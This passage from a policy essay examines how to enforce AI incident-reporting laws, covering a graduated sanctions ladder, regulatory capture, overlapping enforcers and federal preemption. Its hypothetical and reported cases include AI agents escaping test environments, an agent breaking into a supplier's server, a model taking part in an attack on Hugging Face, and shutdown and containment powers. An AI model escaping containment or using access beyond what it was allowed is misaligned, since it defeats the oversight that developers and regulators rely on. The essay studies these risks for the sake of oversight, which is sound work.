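The evidence on companies is less conclusive. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a survey of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank, but hardly ever used them. The survey could not measure whether these regulators achieved more than others. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009), who studied businesses' dealings with Australia's competition regulator, distinguished between answering each of a company's moves in kind and trying to repair the relationship after a violation. The pyramid combines these two ideas, but testing one does not test the other. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*,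 notes that gradual escalation has proved hard to put into practice.

### When the first offence could be a disaster

Gradual escalation suits small, frequent violations, but an AI developer's first violation may be serious and rare. If an authority spent 60 days on each of six steps, it would take about a year to reach the seventh. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. If a developer hides the theft of a model that can help with biological weapons, there may be no time to give it a second chance.

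Ayres and Braithwaite accept that starting with persuasion sometimes fails. It fails when a company meets the regulator only once and has no relationship to protect, but frontier developers would deal with an AI authority for years. It also fails when a company is too irrational to be deterred, and then the regulator needs sanctions that physically prevent harm. A model out of control poses a similar problem, because a fine may influence its developer but does not stop the model.

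Another difficulty is that the law covers only a handful of companies, so an authority might rarely see a pattern of violations. How often it would see one depends on how many reports the companies must file. In the illustrative four-level scheme described earlier, five developers send 60 individual reports a year, or 12 each. A developer that files 2% of its reports late has about a 1% chance of at least three late reports in two years, while one that files 10% late has a 44% chance. Three late reports would therefore be fair evidence of a poor reporting system, even at a single company. Current state laws require very few reports, so an authority might wait many years for that evidence.

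A developer may also be too important to suspend. Hospitals, businesses and government departments may rely on its models, and the developer knows that officials would hesitate to cut them off. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, OpenAI would lose about $110 million a day if it stopped sales, and its customers would have losses of their own. Officials could more credibly threaten to stop one kind of test, or the internal use of one unreleased model, because that might remove the danger without cutting off any customers.

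### An illustrative seven-step ladder

To address these objections, the ladder below includes two exceptions to the rule that a developer starts at the bottom. A developer that deliberately conceals an incident goes to step 5, even for a first offence. If a model poses a grave danger, the authority can go straight to step 6 or 7, whether or not the developer is at fault.

| Step | Conduct that triggers it | Proof the authority needs | Way back down |
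|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction notice | A first late or incomplete report, with no sign of intent | The date of the report and the date in the developer's records on which the clock started | The developer supplies the missing facts and fixes the cause within 14 days; the notice lapses after two years |
| 2. Public notice | A second late report within two years, or no answer to a correction notice | The earlier notice and the new dates; the developer has ten days to reply before publication | The authority publishes news of the repair; the notice lapses after two years without another violation |
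| 3. Mandatory outside investigation | A third late report within two years, or signs of concealment | Written grounds for suspicion, such as missing logs or an employee's account | The investigation ends once the developer has made the repairs that the investigators recommend |
| 4. Daily fine | Refusal to hand over records or make a required repair | A written order and a missed deadline | The fine stops growing on the day the developer complies |
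| 5. Turnover-based fine | Deliberate concealment of an incident, or falsified records | Clear and convincing evidence, put to a court, that a responsible person knew and chose not to report | The court suspends part of the fine and cancels that part after two years without a violation |
| 6. Limits on release or internal use | Repeated concealment, or a dangerous failure that the developer cannot show it has fixed | A second court finding of concealment, or evidence that ties the danger to a particular model or activity | The authority lifts the limits when an independent test shows that the repair works |
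| 7. Emergency shutdown | A model poses an imminent danger of death or disaster, and the developer refuses or fails to contain it | Reasonable grounds for believing so, with a court review within three days | The order ends when the developer proves that it has contained the model, or after 14 days unless a court extends it |

The first five steps penalize developers for violating the reporting duty, not for having incidents. A developer that reports 30 escapes on time faces no sanctions unless one of the escapes reveals a continuing danger.

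The sanctions must also punish late reporting less severely than concealment. A developer with two notices that misses another deadline faces an outside investigation if it reports late, so concealing the incident must put it at risk of a heavier penalty, a fine based on turnover.

Public notice may be a stronger sanction than it looks. Brent Fisse and Braithwaite interviewed executives whose companies had been through scandals and found that the executives cared deeply about their reputation, although bad publicity seldom did serious financial damage. A published violation would also give insurers, investors and government buyers something to act on. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, suggests that all three could press developers to meet safety standards.

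The outside investigation has a precedent in American securities law. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct. This saved the regulator money. A company may accept such terms if cooperating ends its punishment sooner.

The developer should pay for the investigation, but the authority should choose the investigators. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that remark and a recommendation that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

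The authority needs stronger proof to impose heavier fines. An emergency shutdown is the exception, because nobody can assemble a full case during an attack. To compensate for the weaker proof, the shutdown has a short time limit and a court reviews it quickly.

### One developer on the ladder

Suppose that in March 2027 an agent gets out of a developer's test environment and does no damage. Under the four-level scheme, the report is due in 15 days, but it arrives on day 24 because nobody was responsible for the deadline. The authority sends a correction notice but does not fine the developer, which then puts one employee in charge of reporting.

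In September another agent escapes. The employee in charge of incident reports has left and nobody has taken over, so the report is six days late. The authority gives the developer ten days to comment and then publishes a notice with the developer's reply. Two business customers ask what went wrong. The developer assigns reporting to a team so that one resignation cannot cause another late report.

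In February 2028 a developer's AI agent breaks into a supplier's server. The developer must report the break-in within 72 hours. A new model is due for release in three weeks, and a manager tells staff to record the break-in as a network fault. In April an engineer tells the authority what happened.

The authority has grounds for suspicion but no proof, so it orders an outside investigation. The developer refuses to hand over its internal messages and pays a daily fine for 12 days before it complies. The investigators find the manager's instruction, and the authority asks a court for a fine based on turnover. Without that message, the authority could prove only that no report had arrived. The developer could say that its staff had honestly misread the event, and the case would probably end with the investigation and the repairs.

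The court imposes the fine but suspends half of it. The developer takes reporting decisions away from managers with a stake in a release, and closes the route the agent used. After two years without a violation, the suspended half lapses. The earlier notices have already lapsed, so if the developer then files a report late by mistake, it receives a correction notice again.

The authority could have gone further if the danger had continued. If the investigators had found the agent's route still open, the authority could have stopped that kind of test until an independent tester confirmed the repair. If agents had been inside a hospital's network when the engineer called, and the developer had refused to stop them, the authority could have ordered a shutdown the same day.

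### Powers that exist and powers that governments want

A civil penalty is SB 53's only formal sanction for a developer that breaks the reporting rules. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with so few options finds its penalties too harsh for minor offences and too lenient for major ones. The Attorney General can seek stronger orders under other laws, as in the suit against OpenAI, but doing so is slow.

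The European Commission can take more of the steps. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", which resembles the persuasion at the base of the pyramid. A developer that refuses a requested measure risks a fine. But the power to restrict or withdraw applies to models on the market, so it may do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

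California's November 2026 report would add the most severe step, a shutdown order. According to the Governor of California's announcement, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The report also recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut them down. Without that ability, a developer couldn't carry out a shutdown order. SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, would have required developers to have it.

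The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Like step 6, this would limit internal use, but it would apply to a dangerous activity rather than respond to a particular violation. Other recommendations would support the lower steps by shortening the reporting deadline to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and letting the state revoke the licences of auditors who are not independent or competent enough.

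The governor's announcement gives no standard of proof for a shutdown order and no procedure for lifting one, so legislators will have to settle both. Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

A proposed California ballot initiative would go further by creating a commission to oversee frontier companies. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue, modify or revoke a company's annual certification. It could also delay an expansion of a model's capabilities in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Certification would require the state to make a regular decision about every company, so it could ask questions without waiting for a violation. But refusing to certify a major developer would be as politically difficult as taking a television station off the air.

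Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for whole industries. Companies begin by regulating themselves. If that fails, they must write rules that the state approves and enforces. If that fails too, the state imposes its own rules. California seems to be moving up this pyramid. SB 53 makes large developers write and follow their own safety frameworks, while the November report recommends that the state set baseline standards. Developers that want to keep writing their own rules therefore have a reason to press one another to report.

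A shutdown power would be most fragile the first time the state used it. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator whose strongest power is rarely used can lose its authority through a single defeat in court or a political retreat. An order could also fail for practical reasons, such as copies of the model running on computers the developer did not control. The state could reduce the risk by holding regular drills that require each developer to stop a model within a set time while an inspector watches. A developer that failed a drill would receive a correction notice, and the state would learn of the weakness before an emergency.

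## How could several bodies enforce the duty so that capturing one is not enough?

Graduated sanctions work only if someone is willing to impose them. If one office receives the reports, investigates them and decides on the penalty, it is a single point of capture, because winning over that office would be enough to disable enforcement.

Several independent bodies should see every report. Any one of them should be able to impose the lighter sanctions, but the heaviest should require two bodies to agree. Current laws fall well short of this. In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek the main fine for failing to report an incident. In Europe, only the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

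### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have enough at stake to organise. Suppose a weaker rule saves five developers $100 million each and costs 100 million people $10 each. The public loses twice as much as the developers gain, but each person loses too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

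Lobbying can weaken a law before it takes effect. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. Subtler pressures begin once a law is in force.

One way a body can be captured is by depending on the companies for expertise and equipment. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published embarrassing findings, so its dependence shows a risk of capture rather than actual capture.

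An official who hopes to work for a developer may also hesitate to offend it. Such job changes are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models well. In the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues list one contributor who now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Politicians can also pressure an agency by replacing its head or cutting its budget. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said many in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. An underfunded agency may do as little to enforce the duty as a corrupt one. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the enforcing agencies and their resources.

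#### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had most of these problems. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from them, and policed safety on their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. A second report, in May 2010, found that some inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals and sports tickets, mostly before 2007. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and had found no violations.

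On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. The national commission that investigated the disaster blamed it most directly on mistakes by BP and its contractors. It also found that the industry and sceptical political appointees had repeatedly delayed or blocked stronger safety rules, and that the federal regulator's inspectors lacked money and training.

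Nobody has shown that the gifts caused the explosion, and the royalty programme did not handle safety. The shortage of resources and the conflict between earning revenue and enforcing safety probably did more damage. The Interior Department later split the service into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. That removed the conflict but left a single body in charge of offshore safety.

### Three arguments for dividing enforcement

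*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives an economic argument for dividing oversight between regulators. In its model, a regulator can let a company keep excessive profits by hiding what it knows about the company. A regulator who knows everything can charge the company a lot for staying silent. If two regulators each know only part, and neither can be sure what the other will do, each can charge less, and the government can spend less to keep them honest.

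One authority's silence is worth less to a developer if a second authority might act anyway. As a simplified example, suppose a developer would save $100 million if an incident went unpunished. With only one authority, that authority's silence is worth up to $100 million. If a second authority could act on the same report and has a 30% chance of staying silent, the first authority's silence is worth at most $30 million. With a third authority like the second, it is worth at most $9 million. The argument fails if the authorities can coordinate, because they could then sell their silence as a package.

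Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a part in its negotiations with the company, and the same power to sue. The company would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Groups can also become too friendly with a company, or push for more punishment than the public wants, so Ayres and Braithwaite would make groups compete for the role.

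The US Clean Water Act comes close to this by letting affected citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. By contrast, two AI laws, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, give private parties no right to sue over violations.

Elinor Ostrom argued for "polycentric" government, in which several centres of authority overlap. In her early research on police departments in American cities, she found no case in which a large, centralised department served residents better overall than smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. Larger organisations did suit some specialised work, such as crime laboratories. The research measured the quality of policing and did not test for capture. It is relevant here because overlapping authorities need not be wasteful, and one can step in when another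 fails.

### Three bodies, each with a 30% chance of capture

Suppose three bodies can punish a developer for hiding an incident. Each has a 30% chance of capture, and a captured body never acts. Each also has a 5% chance of wrongly acting against a developer that has done nothing wrong. All these figures are illustrative. If the bodies fail independently of one another, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

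| Who must agree | Chance that a real violation goes unpunished | Chance of punishing an innocent developer |
|---|---|---|
| One body, with no others | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14% |
| Two of three | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 66% | 0.01% |

Suppose each of three bodies independently has a 30% chance of being captured and a 5% chance of acting against an innocent developer by mistake. If any one of them can act alone, a developer that breaks the rules escapes only if it has captured all three, which has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the chance that at least one body acts against an innocent developer rises to 14% (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two bodies to agree makes both errors less likely than with a single body, though it misses far more real violations than letting any one act.

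The 2.7% figure is too optimistic because the same pressure can reach all three bodies. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. A group that size can spend on state and federal elections at once.

Suppose that half the time, a shared cause determines whether all three bodies are captured or none is, and that otherwise each is captured independently. The chance that all three fail then rises from 2.7% to about 16% (half of 30% plus half of 2.7%). If enforcement requires two bodies to agree, the chance of failure rises from 22% to 26%.

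A fourth body of the same kind would reduce the 16% only to about 15%. If the shared cause applied a tenth of the time instead of half, all three bodies would fail together only 5% of the time. A few enforcers with different funders, appointing officials and sources of expertise are therefore better than many similar ones.

#### One body for light steps, two for heavy ones

Requiring two bodies to agree, instead of letting any one act, raises the rate of missed violations by about 19 percentage points and lowers the rate of wrongful punishments by about 13.5 points. If half the cases are real violations, letting any one body act is better unless a wrongful punishment is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a missed violation. That threshold falls to 0.7 if the bodies share a cause of capture half the time. If the bodies are independent but only one case in ten is a real violation, it falls to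 about 0.16.

A correction notice passes even the strictest of these tests. Responding to a mistaken notice takes a developer a few hours, while overlooking a late report could leave a broken reporting system in place. A single body should be able to issue notices and order an investigation.

An order to withhold a model from release could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and an obvious mistake could discredit the whole scheme. Such an order should require approval from two bodies, one of which can be a court, and so should a fine based on turnover.

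An emergency shutdown is a harder case, because a wrongful shutdown and a late one can both do serious harm. Waiting for a second body could let a disaster happen, but a captured or panicking official could misuse the power to act alone. One body should therefore be able to order a shutdown at once, with the ladder's three-day court review as the second check.

### Banks with two examiners

American banks offer some of the best evidence on overlapping supervision. State and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks and rate them on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this fixed rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank. The data covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators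 Too Lax?*.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Agarwal and colleagues noted in an early draft that banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

In the early draft, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that capture by the industry explained some of the difference. A year later, they attributed it to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

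Even an honest official can be lenient with an AI developer to protect local jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California has an interest in keeping them there. At least one enforcer should therefore be based outside a developer's home state.

Rotation limits how long leniency can last. Examinations take place every 12 or 18 months, so a bank that gets a lenient state examination soon faces a federal one. But state supervisors partly undid federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The study cannot show whether two alternating supervisors do better than one strict supervisor would.

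### Ireland's lead role in EU privacy law

European privacy law can leave many authorities depending on one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland therefore leads on Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that Ireland had left 98% of its 164 major cross-border cases unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed the figures.

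Other countries' authorities can object to a draft decision, and a board on which they all sit settles the dispute. In December 2020, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the board intervened in 2021, the fine rose to €225 million. Ireland later proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The board required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

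In these cases a second body changed the result. They do not prove that companies had captured the Irish regulator, whose staff may have been overstretched or may honestly have read the law differently. The board could ordinarily step in only once the regulator had produced a draft decision, so it could correct leniency more easily than delay. An AI law could fix this by letting a second body take over a case if the first has not decided within, say, 90 days.

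### What each body can do today

An enforcement scheme needs bodies that can receive reports, investigate them, seek or impose penalties, and tell the public. These powers are now spread unevenly:

| Body | Receives incident reports | Investigates | Punishes | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Reviews reports but cannot compel answers | No | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
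| California Attorney General | If the Office passes them on | Yes, under other laws | Only body that can seek SB 53's fine | Through lawsuits |
| New York's AI office | Yes | Reviews reports and can require more information by regulation | $1,000 a day, but only over a developer's registration | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| New York Attorney General | If the office passes them on | Yes, under other laws | Can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | Through lawsuits |
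| Illinois emergency agency | Yes | Reviews reports | $1,000 a day, but only over a developer's registration | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 |
| Illinois Attorney General | Yes | Reviews reports; can also use other laws | Only body that can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | Through lawsuits |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes | Can demand documents and test models | Fines and limits on sale | No duty to publish individual reports |
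| US federal agencies, such as the FBI | Voluntarily | Yes, if there may be a crime | Prosecution by the Justice Department | Through court cases |
| Courts | No | Only in cases that others bring | Impose or review penalties | Judgments, usually in public |
| Independent verifiers under California's SB 813 | No | Only by agreement with the developer | No | Yearly report on their methods |

Some of these arrangements should make capture harder. Voters in all three states elect the attorney general, while the governor chooses who runs the offices that receive the reports, so no single politician controls both. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, which makes the receiving offices less dependent on each year's budget. In Illinois, fines go into a fund attached to the Attorney General's office, which gives that office a financial reason to enforce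 the law but perhaps also to prefer cases that bring in larger fines.

### Where one body can still block enforcement

Having two bodies does not protect against capture if a case needs both to act. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the report, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the Attorney General sue. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows the Office to pass reports on but does not require it to, so either body can stop a case.

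If each of the two bodies has a 30% chance of capture, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%, which is worse than the 30% for a single body with both powers. The true chance of failure would be lower, because the Attorney General might still hear about an incident from a whistleblower or a journalist.

New York has the same weakness. Illinois avoids it by sending each report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, so a captured agency cannot keep an incident from the Attorney General. A captured Attorney General could still block the fine, which leaves the chance of failure at 30%.

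If the enforcement bodies in California, New York and Illinois fail independently, the chance that none of them punishes a developer operating in all three states is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.3, or about 8%. But their failures are not fully independent, because all three laws use the same core template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lobbyists who narrowed California's definition of a critical safety incident in 2025 therefore also narrowed what New York and Illinois can enforce.

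In the EU, by contrast, fining a model's developer depends on the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, but neither can impose a fine if the Commission does nothing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but only after the Commission has imposed one.

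California could stop relying on a single enforcer without creating a new agency. The Unfair Competition Law, on which the state based part of its case against OpenAI, allows district attorneys and the attorneys of some large cities to sue, as well as the Attorney General. The legislature could amend SB 53 to let them sue over unreported incidents too, perhaps after a waiting period. They would need access to the reports, and few have staff who understand frontier models. But an elected prosecutor in Los Angeles might act when officials in Sacramento would not.

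### Independent verifiers under SB 813

California has also tried to set up outside checks on what developers say. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits from then on. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would further fragment AI rules.

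The idea began as something closer to private regulation. In the early versions that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, the Attorney General would have licensed private regulators for three years at a time. If a developer's model held a certificate from one of them, judges would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a similar system in which government would authorise several private bodies that compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly and create political problems. At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813.

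Competition between verifiers has a serious drawback if developers choose their own. Suppose each of three verifiers independently has a 30% chance of being too lenient. If all three examined a developer, the chance that all would be too lenient is 2.7%. If the developer could choose one, it would have a 66% chance of finding one that is too lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) showed that competition between credit-rating agencies can make matters worse in this way, by letting companies shop for a good rating. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but assigning verifiers to developers would address the problem more directly.

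Legislators later replaced the private regulators with a state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a draft of the bill in July. In that draft, the governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members, and two of the seven would have come from AI businesses. The advocacy group Encode objected that one branch of government would have too much influence. The committee's amendments then gave the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. Legislators dropped the commission before passing the bill.

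The provisions that survived are modest. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers, and requires it to consult working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do can pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found.

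These verifiers therefore do almost nothing to help enforce the reporting duty for now. They receive no incident reports and cannot demand a developer's records. They would become useful if the state assigned them to developers and required them to tell two public bodies about any unreported incident they found. Illinois is closer to this because its audits are mandatory and both the emergency agency and the Attorney General can see the full results.

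### Who should see a report?

New York and Illinois follow California in exempting incident reports from their public records laws. The exemption encourages frank reporting and keeps descriptions of unfixed weaknesses from attackers. But it also protects a captured authority that reads a report and does nothing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, publishes the collision reports that companies testing driverless cars must file, with the company's name on each. Publicity can also make outside enforcement possible. Environmental groups could use the Clean Water Act effectively because companies had to file regular public reports on their own pollution. A right to sue over unreported AI incidents would be much less useful if nobody could find out which incidents a developer had reported.

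California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because it will be anonymous, readers will not be able to tell whether one developer keeps having the same failure.

Under a better arrangement, the authority could keep the method of an attack secret until developers had fixed the weakness, but publish the developer's name, the date and the severity level of serious incidents after 30 days. Developers that reported minor incidents could stay anonymous, since naming them would discourage honest reports.

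The authority should also publish, every quarter, how many reports it received, how long it took to review them, how many it referred to a prosecutor, and how many it closed without action. These figures would not help an attacker. If the authority closed every report from one large developer within a day, legislators would have a reason to ask why.

#### One report, several recipients

A developer should be able to file one form that reaches every authority at the same time. An official tempted to ignore a report would then know that others had it too. In Laffont and Martimort's design, by contrast, each regulator has only part of the information. This limits what each regulator can offer in return for a bribe, but it may leave none of them with enough information to act. Sending the full report to every authority suits a scheme in which any one of them can take the lighter enforcement steps.

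American banks already report suspicious transactions to one office in the Treasury Department, and police and regulators can search its database. But such reports can leak. In 2020 journalists published a series of stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and details of an AI model's weaknesses could do more harm than bank records.

New York partly follows this principle, because it would require copies of any reports that developers file under a federal rule instead of its own. California would not require copies, so one federal office could be the only recipient.

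The short first notice could go to all the authorities, since it need not explain how an attack worked. The technical details could stay on one secure server, open to staff from each authority, with a permanent log of who opened each file and when. If a developer's failure later caused a disaster, investigators could use the log to see which authorities had known about the failure and when.

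## What goes wrong when enforcers overlap, and what limits the damage?

Sending every report to several authorities protects against the capture of any one of them. It also creates extra work, and the authorities may wait for one another to act or give contradictory orders. Most of this damage comes from poor coordination, and rules about who acts first can limit it. The main bill before Congress would instead stop states from imposing reporting duties, which gives up more protection than is necessary to solve the problem.

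### Duplicate reports and duplicate fines

In the first hours of an incident, the engineers who can stop it are usually the only people who can describe it, so every extra form takes them away from stopping it. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents in force, seven proposed and five under consideration. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, when the deadline started to run and what a report had to contain.

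Several authorities may also punish the same act. After Uber concealed its 2016 data breach, it paid $148 million to American states and the District of Columbia. Britain's regulator then fined it £385,000, the Dutch regulator €600,000 and the French one €400,000. The total was less excessive than it may seem, because each European regulator was protecting people in its own country. The harm is greater when each authority sets its fine as if no other would impose one. If three authorities each impose a fine large enough to deter concealment on its own, the total is three times what deterrence requires, and an innocent developer pays all three fines if the authorities make the same mistake.

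### When each authority waits for another

In 2010, eggs contaminated with salmonella made nearly 2,000 Americans ill, and two producers in Iowa recalled more than 500 million eggs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for the safety of eggs in their shells but had never inspected the larger producer, Wright County Egg. Department of Agriculture staff, who were on the site to grade eggs, had noted dirt and insects but had not alerted the FDA.

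The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the underlying problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose an investigation costs an authority *c*, and every authority gains *b* if anyone investigates. A single authority will investigate as long as *b* is greater than *c*. If there are *n* authorities, each would rather let another pay. An authority is indifferent between acting and waiting when *b*, multiplied by the chance that all the others stay out, equals *c*. If all of them behave alike, the chance that nobody investigates is

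(*c* / *b*)^(*n* / (*n* − 1)).

If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that no authority acts is zero with one authority, 4% with two and 9% with three, and it approaches 20% as more join. The earlier calculation for three authorities assumed that an honest one always acts, so it somewhat overstated the benefit of overlap. The remedy for inaction is to decide in advance which authority must act first.

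### Choosing the mildest regulator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose their regulator by choosing what kind of bank to be. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks, known as thrifts, and depended on the fees they paid. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the agency's supervision in 2007.

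A second regulator is of little use if it needs the first one's permission to examine a company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, had backup powers to examine the bank. When it asked to take part in examinations, the bank's primary regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, resisted. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

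AI developers cannot choose between California and New York in this way, because a company that operates in both states must obey both laws. They could choose if a state let them follow a weaker federal rule instead of its own.

### Conflicting orders

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Criminal investigators may want the attack kept secret for longer, so the rule lets the US Attorney General approve a delay. The Justice Department approved two delays for AT&T in 2024, after thieves took call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers.

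AI law has no such rule for resolving conflicting orders. One authority might order a developer to delete every running copy of a dangerous model while another orders it to preserve the model as evidence. The developer would have to disobey one of them, or lose hours while its lawyers asked which order took precedence.

### The case for one national regulator

A single federal regulator would avoid all these problems and would need fewer specialists. Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them. If each of the 50 states wanted ten, they would need 500 in total and would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against biological and other weapons, and secure computers,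 which no private company can replicate. States would probably struggle to replicate them too.

A report is also more likely to leak when more offices hold it. If each office has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the overall risk is 2% with one office and about 18% with ten.

The democratic argument may be the hardest to answer. About one American in nine lives in California, but a developer that changes its testing to satisfy California changes it for everyone. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, whose residents had no vote on the rule. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House makes a version of this argument when it calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with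 consequences for foreign policy and national security.

One objection to having a single regulator is that it would give hackers a single target. In January 2024, hackers broke into systems at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, including one that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but a national store of AI incident reports would attract the same kind of attacker.

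A single body can also be shut down. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks for the federal government, was studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. An executive order had created the board. A regulator created by statute would be harder to remove, but a president could still appoint someone who will not enforce the statute.

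Because experts are scarce, enforcers should share them, but this does not require a single enforcer. A federal laboratory could examine models for any authority that asked, much as one crime laboratory serves many police forces. The OpenAI blueprint proposes that federal law override state laws on frontier safety, but it also warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper" for evaluating models. The content of a national law matters as much as its reach. For example, the blueprint's reporting rule would cover incidents with "deployed models", so it would probably have left out the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

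### What the FRONTIER Act would stop states from doing

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. No state could adopt or enforce new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors expect this to displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they want uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. So far the three states' laws are fairly uniform, since they share most of their definitions.

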